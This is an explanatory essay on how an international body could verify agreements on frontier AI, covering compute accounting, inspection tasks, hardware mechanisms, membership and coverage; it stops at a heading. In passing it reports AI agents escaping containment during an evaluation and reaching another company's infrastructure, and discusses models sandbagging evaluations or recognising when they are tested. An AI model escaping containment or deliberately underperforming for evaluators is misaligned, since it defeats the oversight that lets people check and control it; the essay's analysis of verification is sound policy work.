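# International AI verification bodies: broad membership or a division of tasks

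## What an international AI verification body would do

An international AI verification body would check for its members whether parties keep agreed rules about advanced AI. It could be an organisation or a standing arrangement among states. No such body exists yet. The rules would mostly concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, so they would mostly affect a small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China.

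The case for an international AI verification body starts with rivalry between governments. A government that restrains its own AI companies while a rival's companies carry on puts them at a disadvantage and still faces much of the danger, so it has good reason to refuse any limit unless it can check that the rival is complying. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both gain from cooperating but each finds it safer not to. The paper gives an example of a way out from the end of the Cold War, when new methods of checking missiles made more arms-control deals realistic and eventually made the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty possible.

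Other fields have had verification bodies for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that states do not divert nuclear material from civilian uses into weapons. Its inspectors visit nuclear sites, count and measure the material there, and compare the results with each state's records.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) applies the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and now binds 193 states. Its inspectors oversaw the destruction of declared stockpiles and still visit chemical plants and investigate alleged attacks.

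The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs a worldwide network of seismic, sound and radioactivity sensors that can detect nuclear explosions. Its treaty opened for signature in 1996 but has never entered into force, because several states whose ratification is required have not ratified it. Until the treaty is in force, the organisation cannot send inspectors to a suspected test site.

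### Verification and the jobs next to it

Verification means gathering and assessing evidence on whether a party keeps an agreed rule. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, adds that an ideal scheme would show each side that the other complies while keeping both sides' most important secrets secure. This is difficult for AI because the model, its code and its training data are the most useful evidence for a checker and also the most valuable to steal.

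People often use "monitoring" to mean verification, and there is no sharp distinction between the two. Monitoring is collecting information, whether or not there is a rule to check it against. An analyst who looks for new data centres in satellite photographs is monitoring. If a treaty obliges states to list their data centres and the analyst compares the photographs with the list, that is verification. Harack and colleagues include monitoring and reporting in their definition of verification, but emphasise its more robust forms.

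Standard-setting comes before verification, because nobody can check for a training run or an adequate test until someone has defined what counts as one. People who are good at writing technical standards may not be good at inspecting. When Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN convention on AI safeguards in September 2026, he pointed to the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, for the standards and to the IAEA for verification, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*

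Enforcement comes after verification, once somebody has judged that the evidence shows a breach. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that the IAEA has little enforcement power and refers apparent breaches to states, mainly by reporting them to the UN Security Council. The paper also describes cases where verification and enforcement merge, such as a chip that physically cannot run a forbidden computation and so both proves compliance and enforces it. This is convenient but somewhat worrying, since whoever controls the restriction also controls the chip. The paper suggests that several parties should have to approve any such enforcement action.

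Confirming that a company followed a rule does not guarantee that the rule was worth checking. An inspector might establish beyond doubt that a company trained its model with fewer operations than the limit allows, and the model might still be dangerous. Baker and colleagues leave open whether a technical rule serves its political purpose.

### Rules that a body might check

An inspector cannot verify a goal like "keep AI under human control" until someone turns it into a concrete claim that evidence could confirm or refute. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) examine this step for the two leading AI powers in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*. Four kinds of rule matter most here, and they differ a good deal in how fully an inspector could verify compliance.

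The first is a limit on training compute. Compute is the processing power that developers use to train or run AI systems, and a limit would forbid training runs above a set number of arithmetic operations, or require permission for them. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) considers two violations that a checker would have to detect: an unauthorised run above the threshold and an unauthorised data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses the threshold as a proxy for danger because the better rule is difficult even to discuss while AI safety is still so poorly understood. Under that rule, states would approve a developer's "safety case", a structured argument that a system is safe.

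A second kind of rule would require safety tests. In an example from Baker and colleagues, developers must test every future frontier model for how much it widens access to weapons of mass destruction. If the results show an unmanageable risk, the developer must reduce it, and confirm the reduction with further tests, before deploying the model on a large scale. A checker would need to know that the results are genuine and that the tested model is the one customers later use. Even then, a flawed test could give a misleading result. Harack and colleagues list "sandbagging", where a model performs below its real ability during an evaluation, among the open problems. Looking inside the model instead does not yet help much. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists who advise the UN, says that current techniques for understanding the inner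 workings of frontier systems are too weak to prove anything reliably to another party.

A rule might also require developers to protect their model weights, the numbers a model acquires in training, to a certain standard. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. An inspector can check the guards and locks, but proving that no theft has happened is much harder, because copying a file leaves the original in place. Baker and colleagues do not claim that their methods cover the general cybersecurity of AI companies, but they think some hardware monitoring could help. They also think whistleblower programmes would suit the purpose well, because employees know whether the security rules actually affect their daily work.

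The last kind, incident reporting, would oblige developers or governments to tell others when an AI system does something dangerous. During an evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped containment and reached the infrastructure of another company, Hugging Face. An outside victim also holds evidence of an incident, but an incident that stays within the developer's own network may leave no trace for outsiders to find. A checker then has to work out whether a year without reports had no incidents or concealed ones. A recorder could partly address this. The Paris Call for AI safety and security, a declaration that six governments and ten AI companies had backed by November 2026, envisages something like an aircraft's black box, which would log a system's instructions, tools and intermediate decisions, according to Diario Huarpe's *Regulación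 de la IA*. Defining an "incident" will also be difficult. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether the term means a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash.

Baker and colleagues find that much of the problem of verifying rules about models, data and code is the same whatever the rule. The verifier has to establish which models, data and code a developer actually used, and can then run the agreed tests on them. This is why much of the literature focuses on hardware.

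### Why compute is easier to check than data or algorithms

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief gives five reasons for starting verification with compute, most of which follow from the fact that compute consists of physical machines. First, frontier AI requires compute, and the amount used in training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Second, large clusters of chips are hard to hide because they fill buildings and draw a lot of power. Third, a state can withhold chips more effectively than algorithms or datasets, which can be copied across borders in seconds. Fourth, chips and their operations can be counted. Fifth, the supply is narrow. TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, so a scheme would need the consent of fewer players.

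The counting is simple enough to write down. If a data centre has N chips, each able to perform s operations a second, and runs them for t seconds at an average utilisation u (the fraction of their top speed that they achieve in practice), the total is

C = N × s × u × t

A data centre with 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, performs about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days at 40% utilisation. An inspector who doesn't know the utilisation can assume it is 100%, which gives a ceiling of about 8 × 10²⁵. If the agreed limit is above that ceiling, the inspector can conclude, without examining any code, that this data centre could not have broken the limit alone in those 90 days. If the limit is below the ceiling, the operator has to account for what the chips were doing. Baker and colleagues base their framework on this kind of compute accounting, in which compliant activities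 must explain all large-scale use.

Explaining what a computer is being used for is harder. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that a person standing next to one can learn essentially nothing about the computation inside it without special tools. One such tool is "confidential computing", which some recent chips offer. It lets two parties run a program that both have reviewed on data that neither reveals, and see only the result. But the UN Scientific Advisory Board doubts that this protection would hold against every state-level attacker, the kind that matters in a treaty between great powers.

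Developers can also avoid the count by renting capacity in another jurisdiction, and smugglers can divert chips before anyone registers them. The most powerful consumer graphics cards come close to specialised AI chips in ability, so a scheme that ignores them would miss a source of computing power. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume two further difficulties: that developers will be able to spread a training run over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms may quickly extract far more ability from the same hardware. If algorithms do improve that quickly, developers could train more capable models each year while staying within a fixed compute limit.

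Baker and colleagues accept a narrower target, covering only large-scale use, which they define as the work of thousands of high-end AI chips over several months. They concede that a frontier model might do harm when deployed on a smaller scale. The limit keeps inspectors out of ordinary offices and homes, and it seems a reasonable compromise as long as everyone remembers that the scheme does not cover smaller deployments.

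In 2025 Harack and colleagues judged that rules on data-centre computation could not be verified with the infrastructure then in place, but could be after five years of serious effort. They expected that detailed regulation of AI-enabled weapons would be verifiable only to a limited extent even then. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that estimates for verification hardware that would satisfy rival states range from tens of millions of dollars and two years to "total impossibility".

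### Members, coverage and tasks

As of December 2026, no international body has the power to inspect frontier AI developers. National AI institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute, test advanced systems, but each belongs to a single government. The Paris Call names no international authority that could order a company to suspend a model, and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists the American and Chinese governments among those that have not signed. The two governments agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI. Their leaders promised further cooperation in Shenzhen on 19 November but made no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Calls for something stronger have multiplied, including one from UN Secretary-General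 António Guterres. On 23 November he asked states to develop a framework with "independent and credible oversight" within a year, according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

Anyone setting up an international AI verification body has to decide which states belong to it and which members do which parts of the work. Three terms help separate these decisions. Membership breadth is the number and variety of states that belong. Coverage is the share of the relevant capability, such as AI computing power, that is both inside the agreement and actually checked. Functional allocation is the assignment of distinct verification tasks, from collecting evidence to judging it, to particular members, laboratories or organs of the body.

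A verification body can have more members than another and still cover less of the world's frontier compute. Suppose two states hold 80% of that compute between them and form a body in which each opens three-quarters of its capacity to the other's inspectors. Coverage is 60%. Now suppose 150 other states, which together hold 15%, form their own body and open all of their capacity. Their body has 75 times as many members and a quarter of the coverage. If the two large states then join it but open only a tenth of their capacity, its coverage rises to 23%, still far below the 60% the two reached alone.

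Bodies with the same members can divide their tasks differently. In a body of two states, each might do everything with its own inspectors and laboratories and reach its own conclusions, or the two might hand the sensors to a jointly run office and keep only the judgement for themselves. A body of 150 members might give the technical work to six capable laboratories and the verdict to an elected council. It might instead require every member to take part in every step, but some would then be judging evidence they could not analyse.

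Broader membership may make a verification body more widely accepted, but it may also slow decisions and increase the share of member states without technical expertise. A sharper division of tasks may put the work in competent hands but leave most members to take the results on trust. A designer therefore needs to find out whether broad membership or a division of tasks better predicts whether a body will work, and how much each reduces legitimacy, efficiency and technical capacity.

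## Breaking verification into tasks

A state that breaks a limit on AI training can get away with it if nobody finds the computers, if inspectors find them but bring back nothing useful, if analysts misread the evidence, or if everyone understands the evidence but no one is willing to call it a breach. Each failure involves different people and equipment, so a designer who wants to share the work among members has to separate the tasks first.

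### From the rule to the response

The first task is for members to agree what counts as a breach. Besides the rule itself, they have to settle how to treat a state that keeps inspectors out, because, as Baker and colleagues note, a verifier may then never see direct evidence of a violation. In nuclear non-proliferation, refusing to cooperate can count as a sign of a violation, and an AI treaty could make refusal a breach in its own right. Members also need to agree on a margin, because a state could stay just under the limit in its declared data centres and again in hidden ones, and so exceed it overall. Baker and colleagues suggest a buffer, such as setting the thresholds for declared and hidden data centres at half the overall limit each.

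Next come the declarations. Anyone who owns or uses large-scale compute would report which clusters of chips they own and what they use them for. Ownership is the less sensitive part (the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were). Reports on use would include model weights, data and code, so the verifier would need a way to test them without reading them. Baker and colleagues then break the verifier's job into four claims to check:

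- The declared work happened as described.
- The declared work complied with the rules.
- The declared data centres did no other large-scale work.
- Nobody has an undeclared large data centre, or an equivalent collection of scattered chips.

If all four claims are true, no large-scale violation can have taken place.

The next task is to look for undeclared activity, mostly by tracking chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), recommends this over searching for secret buildings, because developers may be able to spread one training run over many sites and because few factories make the chips. Inspectors would count chips at the factory and then check that they stay where their owners say they are.

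States can do some of the searching alone. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* lists ten methods, five of which need little or no consent from the suspected state. These include satellite images, customs records and financial intelligence. Another three are inspections, which the state has to permit, of data centres, chip factories and AI developers. The last two, location tracking and automatic reporting by chips, need the cooperation of hardware manufacturers. All ten methods have gaps. For example, a state might put a data centre underground and pump its heat into a large body of water.

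International agencies are weak at this kind of searching. Baker and colleagues write that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies, and they suggest that states with modest intelligence services could rely on stronger ones. A third country might trust the United States to watch China and China to watch the United States, since each has an interest in catching the other. That seems reasonable while the two remain rivals, but it gives the third country little protection if they agree to overlook each other's breaches.

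Collecting evidence usually means going to the site. Inspectors count chips, look for tampering, install cameras and interview staff. Sensors can continue some of this work after the inspectors leave. The inspected state will also want to watch the inspectors. In nuclear arms control, the long-standing practice is for the state's representatives to accompany them throughout.

Secrecy is hardest to protect during analysis. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that rival states would build, maintain and secure together. While a company trains a model, its chips or network equipment would produce a "cryptographic commitment", a short string that doesn't reveal the data but can later be used to detect any change to them. The company would later bring the data to the neutral data centre. Software there would check that the data match the commitment and test whether the training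 run followed the rules, and only the result would leave the building. Baker and colleagues describe a further test in which the verifier re-runs random segments of the training and checks that the results approximately match the originals.

Someone then has to judge compliance, by a vote of members or in some other way. The evidence will often be ambiguous. For such cases, Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier start with a request for clarification and a focused investigation. It could then demand more intrusive checks, then a temporary pause of the suspect computers, and finally impose partial penalties. The judges also have to decide who is to blame. If a company rents chips abroad and misuses them, the fault might lie with the company, the cloud provider or a government that knew. One way to settle this is to require providers and host governments to report violations, so that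 failing to report counts against them.

The last task is responding to a violation. States could stop complying themselves, impose sanctions or cut off chip exports. Only states with something to withhold can do much, and they may not be the states that carried out the inspections.

### Methods, training and money

Verification also depends on three supporting tasks, one of which is developing the methods. Baker and colleagues recommend building and piloting the methods first, then paying excellent attackers to break them, and only then manufacturing at scale. Funding has been tiny compared with the cost of replacing insecure hardware. Baker and colleagues count $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one of the main hardware proposals, and a further $2–10 million expected in 2025 for related mechanisms. Replacing four million insecure AI chips, at $30,000 each, would cost $120 billion.

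Inspectors need training, and very few people could provide it for some of the work. One academic whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that the United States has 100–200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students. Another estimated that Europe has at least 200 serious ones. A body could train people to count chips and check seals much faster than to find a flaw that a chip designer had hidden.

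Someone also has to pay. A few rich members could easily cover the budget, but a member that pays for most of the inspections can threaten to stop them.

Some tasks are worth doing twice, particularly when the second check would fail for different reasons from the first. For example, bribing an engineer does not change a power reading, and an honest engineer may know if somebody has tampered with the meter. The answers in the last two columns of this table are inferences from what each task needs.

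| Task | What it needs | Can a few members do it for all? | Should it be done twice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree what counts as a breach | Legal and technical drafting; consent | They can draft the rule but cannot consent for others | No, since two definitions would invite disputes |
| Receive declarations | A secure office; protection for trade secrets | Yes, one secretariat is enough | No |
| Locate undeclared activity | Satellites, intelligence, customs data, chip tracking; often no access | Yes, if they have strong intelligence services | Yes, ideally by rivals |
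| Collect evidence | Site access, escorts, cameras, sensors, trained staff | Yes, though many states could contribute | For a random sample |
| Analyse evidence | Specialists, secure computers, strict secrecy | Yes, and for some work only a few can | Yes, by separate teams |
| Judge compliance | Access to the analysis; the trust of members | Possibly, but others may reject the result | A review is useful; competing verdicts are not |
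| Respond | Trade, technology or security leverage | Partly, but sanctions leak if others keep trading | Several states should act together |
| Develop methods | Researchers, test hardware, funding | Yes | Yes, with one team building and another attacking |
| Train inspectors | Teachers and practice sites | Yes | No |
| Pay | Reliable contributions | Yes, at the price of influence | Several payers are safer than one |

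### Which checks are ready

Baker and colleagues group the methods into six "layers", each of which could in principle check all four claims by itself. One layer uses security features inside the AI chips. Two more use separate devices: network taps that copy data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. When several layers are used together, a cheat has to defeat all of them.

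The methods that rely on people are closest to ready. According to MIRI's survey, physical inspections could begin immediately if states allowed them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms from "currently deployable" to "speculative" and also puts inspection in the deployable group. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little preparation too. Large projects have many potential witnesses. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 to Gemini. But a violator could limit knowledge of the violation to a small, closely watched team, and the number of witnesses will fall as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

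Researchers disagree about how much to rely on these methods. Baker and colleagues treat each one as a full layer of verification, though they admit that its effectiveness is unclear. Harack and colleagues think that methods based on personnel are too unreliable and pose too many security problems to support an agreement alone. The second view seems safer for a treaty between great powers, at least until someone has tested a whistleblower programme against a state determined to suppress it.

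Estimates for devices outside the chip vary more. Harack and colleagues think focused work could produce and deploy some in as little as several months. MIRI's survey gives less than two years to design and test one version of a "flexible hardware-enabled guarantee", a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and records or restricts what the chip does. Ansari places this whole family of designs among the mechanisms that still need research. The estimates differ partly because they cover different devices. A simple power meter is much easier to make than a tap that reads all traffic between chips, which would require engineers to redesign proprietary equipment. Precise checks might also need a sensor on every data-centre chip, which means millions of devices. Several months therefore looks optimistic for anything beyond a first, limited version.

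New features inside the chips would take longest. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the chips to spread widely, a total of five and a half to eight years. Existing security features are available sooner but have a poor record. Baker and colleagues describe a graduate student who broke one of Intel's certified security modules with a laptop in 2020. A foreign intelligence service would have more resources than that student.

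Ansari suggests lowering the standard from tamper-proof to tamper-evident, so that an attacker may be able to open a device but cannot hide having done so. This is closer to what the IAEA does with its seals and cameras. It also means somebody has to inspect the device in person, so better hardware would reduce the number of inspectors needed but not eliminate them.

Some cheaper tools could be ready sooner. A chip can show roughly where it is by answering signals from servers around the world, because no reply can travel faster than light. Ansari reports an estimated cost below $1 million over several years for a network of several dozen servers. But anyone who extracts the secret key the chip uses to sign its replies can fake its location. Software can also estimate from power use and network traffic whether a data centre is training AI. It reached 95% accuracy in cooperative conditions.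 A treaty has to deal with operators who disguise their work, but Ansari found no systematic test of the software against them.

MIRI and Ansari differ on another promising shortcut, limiting how fast data can travel between groups of chips. In an example from MIRI's survey, 128 chips with fast connections to each other and very slow ones to the outside could answer users' questions but could not usefully join a large training run. MIRI thinks this needs only physical access and minor changes to existing technology. Ansari rates limits built into the chips as speculative and warns that developers are learning to train with less communication. Start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models are far smaller than frontier systems, so the limit might work for a while, but a treaty should not depend on it for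 long.

Whether verification is feasible also depends on the kind of agreement. Harack and colleagues judge that states could already verify a project in which they pool AI resources. They give only a "maybe" to detecting and responding to computational emergencies, even after five years of serious effort.

MIRI's survey concludes that the vast majority of the approaches it covers need years of research, but that physical access can often make up for missing technology. A body that started work soon would therefore rely heavily on inspectors inside data centres, so states would have to accept more intrusion at the beginning, when they trust each other least.

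### How capable an inspector has to be

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) argues that evaluators of AI capabilities must be at least as capable as those they evaluate, unlike inspectors of physical facilities. IAEA inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes without being able to build a bomb. AI capabilities have no such physical trace, and a test can show that a model has an ability but cannot prove that it lacks one. Rost was the only rater of the paper's six oversight arrangements and offers the results as hypotheses. The claim about inspectors comes from an earlier theoretical paper, so it needs to be tested on its own merits.

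The claim is mostly right for physical inspection. Someone with a list of serial numbers can count chips without knowing how to train a model. But the claim no longer holds when the inspector has to trust a device that the inspected state might have altered. Harack and colleagues note that nobody can examine the complete structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Finding a hidden flaw in one could take as much skill as putting it there. Inspectors can also count only the chips they get to see, and Rost notes that the IAEA had to develop its methods after Iraq's undisclosed nuclear programme.

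The claim about AI evaluators is too strong. People can often recognise a success they could not have achieved themselves. If a model breaks into a test computer, the evaluator only has to confirm that it got in. The UK AI Security Institute builds no frontier models, yet it has documented models completing cybersecurity tasks at the level of professionals with over ten years of experience.

Rost is much more convincing about the difficulty of showing that a model lacks a dangerous capability. When a model fails a test for one, a weak evaluator cannot tell whether it lacked the ability, needed better instructions or performed badly on purpose. Rost cites evidence that frontier models can recognise evaluations with up to 80% accuracy, which makes deliberate failure somewhat more plausible. MIRI's *Summary*, a plain-language account of its survey, likewise concludes that as of 2026 AI capabilities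 were still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them.

Evaluators might close the gap by using AI themselves. Baker and colleagues consider AI auditors, which could investigate more flexibly than fixed software and then have the company's secrets wiped from their memory. However, the best auditor would probably come from one of the companies under inspection or from its rival, and each side would need to be convinced that the other's auditor was honest.

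Much of AI verification does not involve testing capabilities. Re-running parts of a declared training run takes competent engineers and secure computers, but the engineers don't have to uncover abilities the model may be hiding. The choice of rule therefore affects who can do the work. Checking a compute limit mostly requires counting compute and re-running training, whereas checking a ban on models with a dangerous ability requires showing that the ability is absent.

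Many states could supply people to count chips, maintain cameras and conduct interviews. Neutral states may even have an advantage, and Baker and colleagues suggest that a national verification office could hire citizens of third countries as interviewers. Far fewer states could search for sabotaged hardware. Only the strongest national AI institutes could test models for hidden abilities, and only if they have access. Rost points out that companies let the UK institute test their models voluntarily and can withdraw permission at any time. A treaty would therefore have to guarantee access.

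### An invented example

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the tasks combine. Suppose a state secretly trains a model above the agreed limit. The body locates the data centre with probability 0.9. If it does, inspectors collect usable evidence with probability 0.9. If they do, analysts interpret it correctly with probability 0.8, and if they do, the members judge it a breach with probability 0.5. Each task depends on the one before, so the chance that all four succeed is

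0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.324

The body establishes a breach about 32% of the time, although three of its four tasks succeed at least 80% of the time. If location always succeeded, the overall rate would rise to only 36%. It would rise to about 41% if analysis always succeeded, and to 65% if judgement did.

The same pattern applies to smaller improvements. If the overall probability of success is P and one task succeeds with probability p, raising p by a small amount d adds P × d / p to P, so the gain is largest where p is smallest. Raising the probability of success at judgement by ten percentage points adds 6.5 points to the overall probability, while the same increase for location adds 3.6. If each improvement costs the same, the designer should start with judgement.

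Doing a task twice can increase false alarms, which this sum leaves out. Suppose a second, independent team analyses the evidence and either team can raise the alarm. The chance of a correct analysis rises from 0.8 to 0.96, and the total from 32% to 39%. But if each team wrongly accuses an innocent state 5% of the time, the combined rate of false alarms nearly doubles, to 9.75%. Requiring both teams to agree cuts false alarms to 0.25%, but also cuts the total to 26%. Before paying for a second laboratory, a body therefore has to decide whether it is more worried about missing a violation or accusing an innocent state.

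A cheat can also choose between routes. Baker and colleagues argue that a verification scheme is about as strong as the weakest of its four checks, because a sensible violator will pick the one least likely to catch it. Suppose the state instead lies about a training run in a declared data centre. Everyone knows where the building is, so location succeeds with probability 1, but spotting the lie is hard and analysis succeeds with probability 0.4. With the other numbers unchanged, the body establishes this breach only 18% of the time:

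1 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.18

Better analysis of declared training runs would help most on this route, and better satellites would not help at all. Better judgement would help on both routes.

The best way to improve judgement depends on why it fails. If members hesitate because the evidence is thin, stronger analysis will also make them more willing to decide, and the body should spend its money on analysis. If they hesitate because the accused state is an ally or an important customer, more evidence may change very little.

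## Choosing members: number of states or share of AI capability

Inspectors can enter a data centre only if the host country's government has agreed. A designer choosing members should therefore start by finding out which states hold AI chips, make them, or host data centres that foreign developers rent. A state that does none of these may have other good reasons to belong, but leaving it out creates no gap in the inspections.

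### Where the chips are

Customs records suggest that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, according to *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection from the research organisation Epoch AI. All other countries together have about 18%. The concentration seems to be increasing. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter that relays Epoch's data, puts the American share of new compute at 60–63% a year from 2022 to 2024 and 78% in the first half of 2026. Many countries have practically nothing to inspect. An Oxford University study described in Mreža's *Globalna AI računalna središta* found data centres suited to AI in only 33 countries, and the kind of compute needed for training in only 24.

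China's share is the hardest to estimate. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese numbers in Epoch AI's data on AI supercomputers as lower bounds. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports estimates by two writers who used different methods. Both arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (the H100 is an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit), but they are confident only of the order of magnitude. Smuggling is one reason for the uncertainty. Epoch estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median figure, 660,000, would be roughly a third of the country's total.

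A designer of a verification body can tolerate uncertainty about China's compute because it affects the split between the United States and China much more than their combined share. If China had twice as much compute as Epoch estimates, and the other estimates were right, its share would rise from 10% to 18%, but the two countries' combined share would rise only from 82% to 84%.

A chip's location also doesn't determine who uses it, since cloud companies rent out capacity remotely, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that China can use the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s, about 1 million of them through foreign clouds, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. On those figures, inspectors with complete access to China would still miss more than a fifth of the compute available to Chinese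 developers, unless the countries hosting the foreign clouds also let them in. Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, so the American government could demand records from many data centres outside its territory.

Even fewer places make the chips, and Taiwan's TSMC dominates production. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, which makes China's Ascend chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. According to the MIRI Technical Governance Team, only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines for the most advanced chips, and two South Korean companies and one American company dominate the market for the fast memory those chips need.

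Taiwan has the chip factories that matter most to verification, but it is not a member of the UN, and China would object to its joining any treaty as a state. The body's designers would therefore need a special arrangement to include it. The IAEA offers a precedent, as it inspects Taiwan's nuclear sites even though Taiwan is not a member of the agency.

A membership list based only on hardware would therefore be short. It would include the United States, China, the Netherlands, South Korea, Taiwan in some form, and the main countries that host rented data centres.

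### What each member adds to coverage

If a member holds a share s of the world's capability and inspectors check a fraction v of it, that member adds s × v to the body's coverage. The total is the sum over all members:

coverage = s₁v₁ + s₂v₂ + … + sₙvₙ

Suppose two states hold 90% of the world's AI capability and let inspectors check 80% of their share, while another 150 states hold the remaining 10% and let inspectors check all of it.

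- Body of two: 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72
- Body of 150: 0.10 × 1.00 = 0.10

If the two bodies merged, coverage would be 82%. The two large states could reach the same coverage without admitting other members by raising the share they open to inspection from 80% to just over 91%. A designer with limited diplomatic capacity should probably focus on access to those two. Using Epoch's real shares, coverage from the United States and China alone would be 66% if inspectors checked 80% of what they hold.

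The sum can mislead in two ways. It treats all unchecked chips alike, although a million chips scattered over 100 countries are less worrying than a million in one secret complex. It can also hide a large remainder. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, so a body with 90% coverage would leave about 1.7 million unchecked, about 170 times as many as in the 10,000-chip data centre in the earlier example. Nobody could easily combine all those chips for a single training run, but the body should still ask where the biggest unchecked cluster is.

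A state can be essential because of its share of compute or because another essential state will not join without it. Adding up members' shares measures only the first. A body of every state except China could cover up to 90% of the world's compute, more than the 82% that the United States and China hold together, but the United States would be unlikely to limit its own companies while Chinese companies carried on.

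### Why a small group might work better

A designer can use coverage to decide which states to recruit, but not to predict whether they will join or how much they will agree to as members.

*The Rational Design of International Institutions* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) conjectures that states restrict membership more when rules are hard to enforce or when states are unsure of each other's intentions, and broaden it when they disagree over who gains most. These conjectures predict what self-interested states will choose, so they don't prove that the choice works, but the reasoning behind each is useful.

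The enforcement argument for a smaller group is that states are more tempted to leave the work to others as membership grows. Punishment also becomes clumsier: if one of three states breaks a treaty, the other two may have to suspend their own cooperation to punish it. A smaller group that keeps the benefits for its members gives outsiders a reason to accept the conditions of membership. This argument applies fairly well to AI, because breaches would be tempting and hard to prove.

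According to the argument about intentions, a demanding entry requirement tests whether a state means to comply. The World Trade Organization makes applicants change their domestic rules first, which a government that only wants a free ride will not bother to do. For AI, the obvious requirement is opening data centres to inspectors. Members would learn a good deal about the intentions of the United States or China this way, but almost nothing about those of a state with no data centres, which could sign without giving anything up. The test is also imperfect. Koremenos and colleagues observe that states unwilling to accept the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty generally refused to sign it, but Iraq was a party while it ran its secret nuclear weapons programme.

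The third conjecture supports broader membership. When two rivals bargain alone, each may treat the other's gain as its own loss. More members weaken this effect and create more opportunities to trade one concession for another. This would probably not help much with AI hardware, because adding 150 states that together hold a tenth of the compute would hardly weaken a rivalry between the two that hold the rest. Extra members would matter more in a dispute over access to the benefits of AI, where many governments have something to ask for.

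Koremenos and colleagues also expect larger groups to centralise more, since 150 states would form 11,175 pairs, too many to negotiate separately. The number of members therefore affects the division of tasks, because a body of 150 needs a secretariat for work that two delegations could handle directly.

### Why large coalitions may achieve little

In the 1990s, the economist Scott Barrett argued that environmental treaties have to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving, because no world government can force states to keep them. *Modesty Pays* (Finus 2004) summarizes the standard models of such treaties, in which only small coalitions are stable and they achieve little.

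Suppose there are ten identical states. A state that restrains its AI companies loses 1, but its restraint is worth 0.4 to every state, including itself. No state will do this alone, because it would lose 1 to gain 0.4. If three states act together, each gains 3 × 0.4 − 1 = 0.2. None of the three benefits from leaving, because the other two would then lose by continuing, so they would stop and the state that left would get nothing.

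A group of four is unstable. Each member gains 0.6, but a state that leaves while the other three continue gains 1.2 and contributes nothing. If all ten states cooperated, each would gain 3.

Now suppose each state's restraint is worth only 0.11 to each state, including itself. A coalition of nine would lose by cooperating, so the agreement collapses if any of the ten states leaves. The coalition of ten is therefore stable, but each member gains only 0.1. In this model, a large coalition is stable only when its members gain little from cooperating.

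The argument's weak point is its assumption that outsiders get the benefits without restraining themselves. In the first case, a state that leaves a lasting coalition saves 1 and loses the 0.4 it gained from its own restraint, for a net gain of 0.6. If members also received something worth more than 0.6 that outsiders could not get, all ten would stay. Reliable access to advanced chips might be valuable enough. Climate negotiators have nothing comparable to offer, because countries that refuse to sign still benefit from a stable climate.

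*Renegotiation-Proof Climate Agreements with Full Participation* (2009) shows that an efficient agreement among all states can hold if they value the future enough, because a state that cheats faces a later punishment that the others would still be willing to carry out. This result is less reassuring for AI, since a government that expects a decisive lead within two years has little reason to fear a punishment in the fifth year.

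### Admitting states one at a time

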